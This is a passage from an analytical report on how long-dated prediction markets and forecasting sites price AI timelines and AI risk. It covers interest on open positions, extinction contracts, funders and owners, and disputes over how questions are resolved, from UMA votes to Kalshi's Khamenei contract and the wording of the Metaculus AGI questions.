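Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the bias, partly because distant events are harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to money. That seems plausible, but all his traders had good evidence and none was an enthusiast, and enthusiasts are the ones who push a price to the wrong end of the range. A market on AI doom probably attracts more of them, so his figure for the bias looks more like a minimum than a typical value.

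### What platforms now pay on open positions

In Maresca's simulation, paying interest on positions removed about 83% of the extra error and brought the share of wealth in the market back up to 62%. Platforms have adopted the idea unevenly. Kalshi started paying 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024. By December 2026 it paid 3.50%, to eligible US users whose balance averaged at least $250 over the month. If the market rate is 4% and the failure risk is unchanged, a 3.50% payment would put the upper end of the worked example at about 7.6%.

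In March 2026, Polymarket was paying 4% on only 13 listed events, all concerning elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. None concerned AI, so a trader correcting a Polymarket price on AI in 2030 faced the full range, up to 20%. Gebele and Matthes add that selective rewards could worsen the distortion. A trader can hold both YES and NO on a rewarded event and collect 4% with almost no risk from the outcome, which gives her less reason to lock up money in an unrewarded market. They don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

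In July 2026, the US brokerage Interactive Brokers advertised 3.13% interest on contracts from the exchange ForecastEx. Like Kalshi and Polymarket, it calculates interest on a position's current market value, not on what the trader paid. So if a trader buys NO at 85 cents and the price moves further from the truth, to 70 cents, the trader earns interest on 70 cents.

Polymarket can also shrink the discount without paying interest when a question has several possible winners, such as which of three companies will lead a ranking. A trader who holds NO on companies A and B is sure to collect at least $1, because at most one of them can win. The platform's program can release that dollar at once and leave the trader with a YES on company C. This method doesn't work for a stand-alone yes-or-no question about AI in 2030.

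Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, proposed going further and having the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio. That would offset more of what traders give up by waiting, but it conflicts with the rule that customers' money should stay in safe assets, and a bad year for the portfolio could leave the operator without enough money to pay traders. Kalshi's request to let large traders post less than full collateral would also reduce what traders give up by waiting, because it would tie up less of their money. That would narrow the range but make it more likely that somebody can't pay.

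### Contracts that cannot pay the winner

The price of a contract on human extinction contains no information about the probability of extinction. A YES contract pays only if nobody is left to collect, so it is worth nothing to anyone who holds it to the end. A NO contract pays only if humanity survives, but so does government debt, so a trader choosing between the two can ignore the risk of extinction. NO is therefore worth D whether the true chance of extinction is 2% or 50%, and in the four-year example traders have no incentive to correct any YES price up to about 18 cents.

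Such a contract can still trade, because a YES buyer may hope to sell later to a more frightened buyer. Users of Manifold, a play-money site, once put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at 30%, according to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post by a developer at a rival play-money site. He compares long-dated markets like this one to Manifold's "stonks", which never pay out and reward people only for guessing what other traders will do next.

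A collapse short of extinction causes a milder version of the problem, because payment would depend on the operator, its bank and the courts continuing to function. If a catastrophe with a 2% chance would leave the operator able to pay a fifth of what it owed, YES would be worth about a third of a cent. The upper limit of the price range hardly moves, so the range widens downward.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that an extreme utopia would make settlement difficult too. Some bettors avoid this by choosing an outcome that leaves both sides able to pay. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if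 the probability of such growth is 20%. But they would collect their winnings in a much richer country, where an extra dollar probably matters less, so they may need to think the probability is above 20% to want the bet.

### Prepaid bets and later panels

Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can then spend the money before the extinction they expect. The economist Caplan (2017) gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will end the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

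Yudkowsky's bet is a loan to him at about 5.5% a year above inflation, forgiven if the world ends. It is hard to infer a probability of doom from it because the answer depends on how much he discounts future money for reasons other than doom. If he discounts it by 2% a year, the bet is good for him when he puts the chance of doom above 35%. If he discounts it by 5% a year, the threshold is 6%.

Shorter bets are more informative because the discount rate matters much less. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a transfer of €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. The same calculation, starting from April 2024, gives a threshold between 40% and 46%. But Colbourn wanted to fund PauseAI and may have valued the publicity, and either motive would justify the bet at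 a lower probability.

The optimist bears the counterparty risk directly, because no clearing house or collateral pool backs the promise to repay. In the Colbourn bet, a lender who could earn 5% above inflation elsewhere needs to be about 60% sure of repayment to come out ahead, even if he thinks doom is impossible. A borrower who sincerely expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. A mortgage on the borrower's house would reduce this risk. These bets are also private deals between two people, so they never combine into a market price. Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says that nobody had offered to repeat Yudkowsky's side until Colbourn accepted a $250 version.

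The other remedy is to have traders bet on a judgment about the catastrophe, such as the probability of extinction by 2100 that a named panel will give in 2028. The market would pay out according to the panel's answer. Traders would probably still be alive to collect, and cutting the wait from four years to two would also roughly halve the range in the worked example, to about nine points. However, traders would earn money by predicting the panel's answer, even if they thought it was wrong. If the panel is too relaxed or too alarmed, a market that predicts its answer accurately will reproduce its error.

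### What websites without stakes avoid

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so they lose no interest while they wait for a question to resolve. If the site closed, they would lose their scores but no deposit. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 2% chance can enter 2% whether the question resolves in 2030 or 2060, without putting up 49 times as much capital as someone on the other side, so the no-correction range doesn't apply.

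Extinction questions still cause trouble, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if the answer is yes. Under a Brier score, someone who honestly says 5% gets a small penalty whenever the question can be scored, and someone who says zero gets none, so a forecaster who cares only about points should enter zero. The published figure stays above zero because forecasters are honest or want to be seen taking the risk seriously, and the scoring rule doesn't create either motive.

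Forecasting websites like Metaculus also lack the reward that markets offer for correcting other people. If a market puts the price of an event with a 2% chance at 60%, anyone who knows better can make a lot of money by betting against it. On Metaculus, the same person adds one forecast to a median and waits years for a score. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* suggests giving more weight to people who have done well on short-term questions, so that the reward comes sooner. This assumes that skill at near-term questions carries over to distant ones, which the post calls only tentatively true.

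It isn't clear how much the missing money reduces accuracy in practice. A 2026 analysis in the magazine Asterisk, by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, could not compare Metaculus's accuracy with that of the real-money markets because they had too few questions in common. Within Kalshi and Polymarket, higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more. So money seems to help on longer questions, where the wait gives traders the most reason to invest it elsewhere.

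## Dependence on a few funders and owners

A forecasting site without stakes can't charge trading fees, so it needs outside money to pay the people who write its questions and judge the outcomes. For forecasts of AI timelines and risks, that money has mostly come from a handful of philanthropic funders. When one of them leaves, readers of the forecasts can end up much like customers of a failed exchange. They may be worse off in one respect, because an insolvent exchange usually gets an administrator who works out what it owes, while nobody is responsible for resolving a site's open questions after its grant runs out.

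### Who has paid for AI forecasts

The largest grants came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting in 2015 and made it a separate programme in 2024. By late 2025, its *Forecasting* listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million.

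Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus totaling about $11.9 million. Three paid for the platform itself: $5.5 million in May 2022, $3 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*) and $2.75 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*). This pattern suggests that Metaculus needed new money from the same funder each spring from 2022 to 2024.

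In December 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, received a three-year grant of $6.3 million (Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*). It received another three-year grant, of $10.08 million, in February 2025 (Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). A further $1.07 million over two years went towards a panel of AI experts that looks very much like LEAP. Together, the institute and Metaculus have received about $29 million from one funder.

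Grants last two or three years, but AI questions often take much longer to resolve. The institute's February 2025 grant runs until about February 2028, ten months before LEAP's last surveys, and the panel's electricity question for 2040 can't be settled before 2041. If the institute relied only on three-year grants, it would need five more in a row to still be funded then.

### Two funders that left

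The FTX Future Fund gave Manifold $1.5 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*, and gave Metaculus $20,000 about three weeks before FTX's bankruptcy. The fund ended when the FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022. Users of both sites were therefore exposed to FTX even if they had no account there.

Manifold had also received more than $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, but it still needed income. In May 2024, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) described its growth and revenue as unimpressive, and the company planned to add real-money betting partly to stay in business. It launched a currency that users could redeem for cash in September 2024 and dropped it six months later.

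Coefficient Giving's exit was more orderly, although it came quickly for applicants. In its December 2025 newsletter, it announced a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. It planned to award $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving updated its *Request for Proposals* to say that the Forecasting Fund was winding down and that it would probably fund fewer projects. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

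Unlike FTX, the funder still has its money and still makes what Coefficient Giving calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The change in route probably still matters. A platform that forecasts AI progress should fit that fund well but now has to compete with other kinds of AI work, while one that mostly forecasts wars or epidemics has to look for money elsewhere.

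A second funder is making a similar change. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed several small forecasting projects, is closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a successor focused on AI safety and governance, with forecasting as one of its supporting fields. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the old fund's managers will still direct up to three-quarters of its remaining balance.

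### The end of Metaforecast

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that builds estimation software, is a less clear case. In June 2026, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) announced that its founder, Ozzie Gooen, was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. QURI now has no full-time staff. It has enough money to host its main tools for at least four years, but it is shutting down Metaforecast, which had stopped working some time before.

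According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, Metaforecast collected about 2,100 open questions from more than ten platforms, including Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, and updated them daily. A policy analyst could use it to see whether one platform's forecast was out of line with the others. It kept no archive of the platforms' past forecasts.

Funding was only part of the reason Gooen left QURI for DeepMind. He cited a tight computing budget and a belief that advanced AI may arrive soon, which made the DeepMind job look more valuable. He also wrote that raising money had been hard, and that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme had both closed fairly quickly. QURI depended on a few funders and, towards the end, on Gooen himself, and DeepMind, a company whose progress forecasters try to predict, then hired him.

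### Where the other platforms stand

Metaculus is still running. Its current tournament ends on 1 January 2027 and offers $5,000 in prizes. On 1 December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported Metaculus's latest contest between professional forecasters and 274 AI forecasters. Metaculus also sells sponsored tournaments, private copies of the platform and the services of professional forecasters (Metaculus, 2026).

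Metaculus has found clients outside philanthropy. *The State of Metaculus* (2025) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included aggregate forecasts in its respiratory disease outlook for the first time in 2024–25, and that more than 17,000 people registered for a $25,000 contest with the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Without a published budget, it is hard to judge whether such work can replace grants that averaged nearly $4 million a year.

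Manifold went back to play money in March 2025 with a team of three. In a letter to its investors, it said it planned to earn money from businesses through a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments, and to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. It noted that many of its active users worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That could make its AI forecasts better informed, but it also means that Manifold hopes to be paid by the kind of company its questions are about. In February 2026, its users had a market open on its next change of business model.

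Good Judgment, which also runs the public site Good Judgment Open, sells its superforecasters' work to clients, so the end of a grant programme threatens it less. INFER is backed by RAND, a large research institution, and has already kept running after a change of host. RAND also uses other organisations' forecasters. In October 2025, RAND and Metaculus launched a joint policy challenge with $10,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus's list of projects.

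### Whether funders shape the forecasts

People who worry about funder influence can point to the grants' stated purposes. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million to provide the funder, its grantees and others with better planning tools for risks such as those from AI and synthetic pathogens, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*. Later in 2022, Metaculus's chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, named AI as one of the company's four main areas and announced a dedicated AI team in a company post. The link is more direct in Coefficient Giving's description of its closed fund, which paid for tournaments on questions relevant to Coefficient Giving's other focus areas.

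The evidence that funding influenced Metaculus's choice of four areas is weaker than the dates make it look. The funder had already paid for an AI forecasting tournament there, so Metaculus's interest in AI came before the large grant. Two of the areas, climate change and nuclear security, aren't in the grant's stated purpose. Dempsey said the choice followed from the company's mission, which may be true, but a chief executive would probably say that either way.

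Two descriptions exist of the grant for the expert panel, LEAP. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes experts forecasting "potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". The Good Ventures version describes a panel on AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. LEAP's questions about self-driving cars, working hours and electricity fit the broader description, so if the funder wanted a panel about danger, the result was wider than that.

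There is also some evidence that funders didn't determine the results. LEAP's median estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe for 2030 were no higher than 1%, even assuming rapid AI progress. The institute published them, although a funder that spends heavily on preventing such a catastrophe might be expected to prefer higher estimates. Open Philanthropy also supported a Metaculus tournament on the budgets of the two main US science agencies, where professional forecasters made the unalarming prediction that funding would stay steady.

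The funder's defenders can add that its grantmakers predict the outcomes of their own grants and check those predictions later, so it would lose by paying for flattering numbers. In its 2025 call for proposals, the funder asked for accuracy under proper scoring rules and expected only a minority of projects to focus directly on catastrophic risks.

The evidence here suggests that funders influence which subjects get forecasts, but not that they influence the probabilities. The choice of subject still affects policy. A minister looking for a figure on AI catastrophe will find several, while someone who thinks the larger risk is that AI disappoints investors may find none, and may conclude that experts don't worry about it. Grants can also affect who takes part, and a later section covers how much the forecasters overlap. A better test of funders' influence would compare a platform's questions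 before and after a large grant with those of a similar platform that never received one.

### Two companies with most of the trading

Real-money markets, by contrast, attract plenty of money, but two companies handle nearly all of it. As of August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket had 93.3% of trading over the past month across the 40 venues tracked by the data site DefiLlama, and Kalshi alone had 75.7%, according to The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart*. By late September, Kalshi had 80.5% of weekly volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

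The dollar figures behind those shares vary widely between sources. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that combined monthly trading on the two platforms rose from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports. DefiLlama's total for all 40 venues was only $14.87 billion over 30 days ending in August. Different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) counts potential payouts, not the cash traders paid, so a YES contract bought for 43 cents counts as a dollar, and so does a long-shot combination bet bought for 5 cents. Such combinations made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in third-quarter volume, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

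Even national politics is a small part of this business. Radde (2026) found in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that trading on those elections came to $2.7 billion over the whole cycle. That is about 5% of the two platforms' trading in July alone. Contracts on AI timelines are presumably smaller still. They exist because companies that depend on sport for their income think they are worth listing, and either company could stop listing them without losing much income.

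Smaller platforms don't offer much of a fallback. Two start-ups, Trepa and Fireplace, announced their closure within 90 minutes of each other in August 2026 and gave users until 30 September to withdraw their money. Trepa paid users according to how close their numerical forecasts were, a format that might have suited questions such as how much electricity AI will use. It had raised $420,000. In October, Kalshi raised $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to *Kalshi Ended Donald Trump Jr.’s Advisory Role Over 1789 Capital’s Stake* (2026). That was more than 20 times the total Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme had granted.

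### What the owners could gain from a number

An exchange earns a fee on each trade regardless of who is right. Robinhood, a broker that offers event contracts, made $173 million from them in the third quarter on volume of $16.4 billion, or about one cent per contract if that volume counts potential payouts. Such a business has no direct reason to prefer 10% over 40% on an AI question, but it does have a reason to prefer questions that attract trading and prices that make news. A dull market on a 2035 outcome generates little trading or news, even if it is well calibrated.

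An operator with an in-house trading arm is less neutral than one without, and investors have interests too. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange and sells market data, has invested $1.6 billion in Polymarket. It stands to gain if banks and newspapers come to treat Polymarket's prices as data worth paying for.

The political connections have drawn the most attention. Donald Trump Jr., the US president's son, became a paid adviser to Kalshi in January 2025. That August, his venture capital firm, 1789 Capital, invested tens of millions of dollars in Polymarket (Primack 2025, *Scoop*). The firm increased its stake in August 2026. On 12 November 2026, Kalshi announced that it and Trump Jr. had agreed to end his role there, but he still advises Polymarket.

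Democrats had won both houses of Congress a week earlier and planned to investigate the family's business links with the two companies, according to ABC News' *Donald Trump Jr. exits advisory role at prediction market Kalshi* (2026). The CFTC has backed the industry's expansion under the Trump administration. Both companies deny that the relationship affected regulation, and Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, conceded only an "optics issue". This is not evidence that anyone altered a price. The more practical concern for someone relying on a forecast is that whether a long-dated market stays legal may depend on which party is in power.

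Media companies that partner with prediction markets get a constantly updated number to show their audiences. The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* argues that each new partnership with a broadcaster, league or financial firm makes the industry harder to regulate later. The institute is a progressive think tank that favours tighter rules, but the incentive seems real. A newsroom in business with a platform also has less reason to ask how the platform arrives at its price.

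A forecasting platform owned by an AI developer would have a more direct conflict of interest on AI questions. Meta, which builds its own AI models, held talks about buying Kalshi, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026), though accounts differ on why the talks failed. The purchase would have given Meta the leading market on questions such as which company will have the best model. Meta is now developing its own play-money app, Arena, which may raise the same concern in a milder form.

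### Forecasts from companies that trade

AI forecasters are now entering the field, which adds another set of owners. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, while a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Funders short of money therefore have a reason to switch. Open Philanthropy had already given Mantic, an AI forecasting start-up, $610,000, partly to apply its technology to AI governance (Open Philanthropy).

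Some forecasting companies also trade. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, says it is beating the stock market. Trading profits are good evidence of skill, and they could free a forecaster from relying on grants. But a firm could buy YES at 43 cents on an AI question and then give a ministry a forecast of 60%. If the ministry published the forecast and the price rose to match it, the firm would gain 17 cents a contract before the question resolved. Readers need to know about the firm's position even if it sincerely believes its forecast.

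These systems also tend to use a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software to guide its research. A forecast of when OpenAI or Anthropic will reach some milestone may therefore depend on that company's own model. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the forecast as it was first made.

### Records that outlast an operator

How much a reader loses when a platform closes depends on who else holds a copy of its records. Two small firms that closed in August illustrate this. Fireplace was only a trading interface for Polymarket, so its users' positions carried over. Trepa ran its own mechanism and had nowhere to transfer its users' positions.

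Metaculus is more open than most forecasting websites. As a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, it has committed to widening public access to forecasts. It gives researchers access to its data and offers an interface that lets programs read its questions. It has also made its code public, as *Metaculus Is Open Source* explains, and by early 2025 a dozen organisations had copied it.

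Those copies preserve the software but not the forecasts. If Metaculus closed, one of the dozen holders could reopen a similar site within weeks. It could not check an old aggregate forecast without every forecaster's latest entry and the order in which the entries arrived, because the published median is weighted by recency. A saved chart shows what Metaculus published on a given day, but not whether the calculation was right. The charter commits the company to public access while it exists, but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the servers afterwards.

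Funding records can also disappear. Coefficient Giving has promised to keep the page describing its Forecasting Fund online only until the end of 2026.

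## How questions are worded, resolved and reported

Even a platform that stays solvent and funded has to resolve its questions, which means deciding what happened. The resolution settles every bet and score, and it depends on the question's exact wording and on who applies it. An aggregate forecast is therefore the probability that a particular judge will give a certain answer to the question as written. This is nearly always the same as the probability of the event for an election, but the two may differ for a question about AGI, because the people who write, judge and quote the question can each interpret it differently.

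### Polymarket's oracle

A program on a blockchain can't access outside information on its own, so most of Polymarket's international markets get their outcomes from UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project. UMA's "optimistic" oracle accepts any proposed answer that nobody challenges.

According to Polymarket's documentation, once the event is over, someone proposes the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. If somebody does, a new proposal is made and another two-hour window opens. A second dispute sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA's token. They spend a day or two debating on UMA's Discord server and about two days voting, so a fully contested market takes four to six days to settle.

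Most markets accept proposed outcomes only from a list of approved addresses, as PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* explains, although the documentation says anyone can propose one. UMA began enforcing the list in September 2025 because beginners kept proposing too early or getting the answer wrong. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) counted 177 approved addresses that November and reported that incorrect proposals had fallen by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. UMA says that to qualify, an address must have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95% of them correct. Anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome.

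Disputing costs little compared with what it can win. A trader holding 100,000 losing contracts would collect $100,000 if a vote went the other way. Getting to a vote takes two disputes, which puts $1,500 at risk if the same trader pays for both, so it is worth trying whenever the chance of winning the vote is above about 1.5%. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Polymarket had logged more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025. The platform has also grown, so the increase doesn't show that the whitelist failed.

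UMA weights votes by the number of tokens behind them. It also rewards voters who side with the majority at the expense of those who don't, so each voter has a reason to predict how the others will vote. When the answer is clear, everyone expects everyone else to choose it, and the system works. But when the wording is unclear, the safest vote may be whatever the largest holders are expected to choose, or whatever UMA decided last time. Even a 95% to 5% vote is therefore weak evidence that the question had a clear answer.

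A Wall Street Journal investigation of these voters, summarised by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. According to Briefs (2026), a Bloomberg analysis found that nine anonymous wallets dominate the process and that traders contested 230 contracts in April 2026, with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

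A defender quoted by DL News reporter Craig argues that UMA voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules because they want the system to last. That is true of the holders as a group, but a large holder who sways a vote against the rules keeps the winnings, while all the holders share the damage to UMA's reputation. The figures don't show how often a conflicted voter changed a result. Measuring that would require comparing each vote with the outcome the wording supported.

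Polymarket may eventually replace UMA. The Paypers reported in 2026 that a new token might take over the handling of disputes. However, the security firm OpenZeppelin has audited a UMA-owned contract that connects its oracle to Polymarket's version 2 markets, and in late November 2026 Polymarket's documentation still listed UMA as handling disputes. Bets on whether an asset such as bitcoin will rise or fall over a short period are an exception, and settle automatically on an average price from the data provider Chainlink. Hyperliquid, a rival exchange, has gone further and settles its outcome contracts with automated newsfeed software run by the operators of its blockchain. Automated settlement takes the decision away from token holders, but someone must name the data source in advance, and many AI questions have no suitable source.

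### Markets that turned on a word

In spring 2026, traders put more than $60 million through a Polymarket market on whether Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The outcome went to a UMA vote, which Polymarket can't override, but Polymarket posted a note telling voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. UMA's voters then chose "No" with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

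Polymarket's position has some logic, since a market can't stay open indefinitely in case new facts emerge. But traders who correctly forecast the sale lost their money. The market's record shows that Strategy didn't sell by 31 May, while the company's filing shows that it did, so a researcher who tests Polymarket's calibration against its resolutions will score this market incorrectly. Polymarket's rules forbid clarifications that change a question's fundamental intent, and the two sides disagreed about what that intent was.

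The largest dispute of 2025 was over a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. In late June he wore a dark jacket and trousers that many news outlets called a suit, and someone proposed "Yes". UMA's voters rejected that answer in three votes, each time with about 93% of the voting power, and the market resolved to "No" on 8 July, according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

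The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that trading reached $242 million, with more than 57% of it taking place after the market should have settled. By then everyone had seen the outfit, so most of the money was a bet on how UMA would vote. YES never traded above 20 cents in the final stretch. PolymarketGuide suggests that traders who knew UMA's earlier decisions priced the contract accordingly, and that many of the loudest objectors were newcomers. If so, the price was a good forecast of UMA's vote, but outsiders could not use it to judge whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit.

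UMA's voters have also confirmed events that arguably hadn't happened. In March 2025, a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to "Yes" although the two governments had no official agreement, Craig reports. Two months earlier, traders who had bet that the US wouldn't ban TikTok before May protested when a $120 million market resolved against them.

Some questions use wording that can't be judged when the event happens. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a $345 million market required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the US and Iran, and the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Nobody can observe permanence when a deal is signed, so the voters judging the market had to forecast whether the peace would last. A question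 about whether a government will "permanently" restrict some kind of AI would pose the same problem for its judges.

### Kalshi's rulebook and the Khamenei contract

Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, staff apply the contract's terms to information from the source named in the contract, which can take from one hour to more than twelve. In unclear cases, the Outcome Review Committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding decision. Kalshi can also settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable. Traders have no independent appeal or outside ombudsman, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

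Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own markets under rules filed with a federal regulator, whereas the people who decide outcomes on Polymarket are harder to identify. But a trader who thinks Kalshi got the answer wrong has to complain to Kalshi or go to court.

In January 2026, Kalshi listed a contract titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" On 28 February, US and Israeli strikes killed him. Many holders of YES expected a dollar per contract. But InGame reported that under the contract's terms, if he left office solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before his death.

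That clause changed the meaning of the price. Let q be the chance that he leaves office alive before the deadline, and d the chance that he dies in office before it. The contract pays $1 if he leaves alive and, if he dies, roughly its own price, V. Ignoring the time value of money, this gives

V = q + dV, so V = q ÷ (1 − d).

Suppose, for illustration, that q was 5% and d was 20%. The contract would have been worth 6.25 cents, while the chance that he would be out of office would have been 25%. Traders who had read only the title would have paid more than 6.25 cents, so the market price probably blended two different forecasts that a reader could not separate.

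Trading continued after the first reports of his death, until Kalshi paused the market and settled it at the earlier price. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, responded that the clause had been in the published rules from the start. Kalshi refunded all fees and net losses, and Mansour wrote that "no trader lost money on this market" (Breen, *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*). Some traders disagreed and posted evidence of losses. A well-known professional who trades as Domer argued that Kalshi should have paused the market earlier and cancelled every trade made after the attack began.

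Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after ‘death carveout’* describes a class action that customers filed over $54 million in bets. They argue that Kalshi knew death was the most likely way for an elderly autocrat to leave office with an American fleet nearby. Kalshi has a serious reason for the death carveout, since a contract that pays out when someone dies can give a trader a motive to have that person killed, and US law lets the CFTC prohibit contracts involving assassination or war. That reason justifies the carveout better than it justifies the market's title, which most traders would read first. On 2 March, Kalshi filed an amendment that wrote the practice into its general rulebook and allowed it to stop trading when it reasonably believes that a death has occurred or is imminent.

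Other platforms had listed the same event under different wording:

| Platform | What the contract asked | Result after his death |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Would he be out as Supreme Leader? | Settled at the last price before his death |
| PredictIt | Would he leave or otherwise vacate office by 1 May? | YES |
| Gemini | Would he remain in office through 31 March or later dates? | NO |
| Polymarket | Would he be out by 28 February? | Disputed, and still unpaid on 3 March |

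Polymarket's terms counted death as leaving office, but traders argued over whether enough credible outlets had confirmed Khamenei's death before midnight. They had wagered more than $115 million, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). Before the strikes, a newspaper could have printed these prices side by side and wrongly told readers that the differences showed disagreement about Iran.

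### Staff, question creators and future panels

Metaculus's staff resolve its questions, and they can decline to give an answer. They mark a question "ambiguous" if the facts are too uncertain, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question was underspecified or rested on an assumption that failed. Forecasters get no score in either case. Because they haven't deposited money, they lose much less than traders would on a market. But the site's track record covers only the questions that staff could settle, so if AI questions are annulled more often than election questions, a good overall record is weaker evidence that the AI forecasts are accurate.

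On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally decides how it resolves. They can choose yes or no, settle at a percentage, or cancel the market, and Manifold's moderators can step in if a resolution is plainly wrong. This arrangement lets anyone open a market on an obscure AI question in a minute. But the creator may also hold a position in the market, although careful creators promise not to bet on their own questions.

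These procedures differ widely when the outcome is one the question's author never considered. In December 2024, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi agreed to share the world blitz chess title instead of playing on. A question asking which player would win allowed for only one champion. Metaculus could annul such a question, and a creator on Manifold could settle it at 50%. UMA's voters can choose an option for unknown or evenly split outcomes. Kalshi could fall back on the last traded price, which would pay holders of contracts on the favourite more than holders of contracts on the outsider, even though the players shared the title.

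LEAP has its own members vote to resolve some questions that no statistical agency will ever answer, including the arrival of AGI. Forecasters therefore have to predict what other panellists will think several years from now, after some have left and others have joined. A change in membership could alter the outcome even if AI developed exactly as a forecaster expected.

### What the AI questions actually ask

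Metaculus has two widely quoted questions on AGI. The easier one asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and score at least 90% on a test of using common sense to work out what pronouns refer to. It also has to score at or above the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths exam, working from images of the pages, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

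The harder question drops the word "weakly". It requires a system to

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it and can send text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, with no subject below 75%;
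- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a standard programming benchmark.

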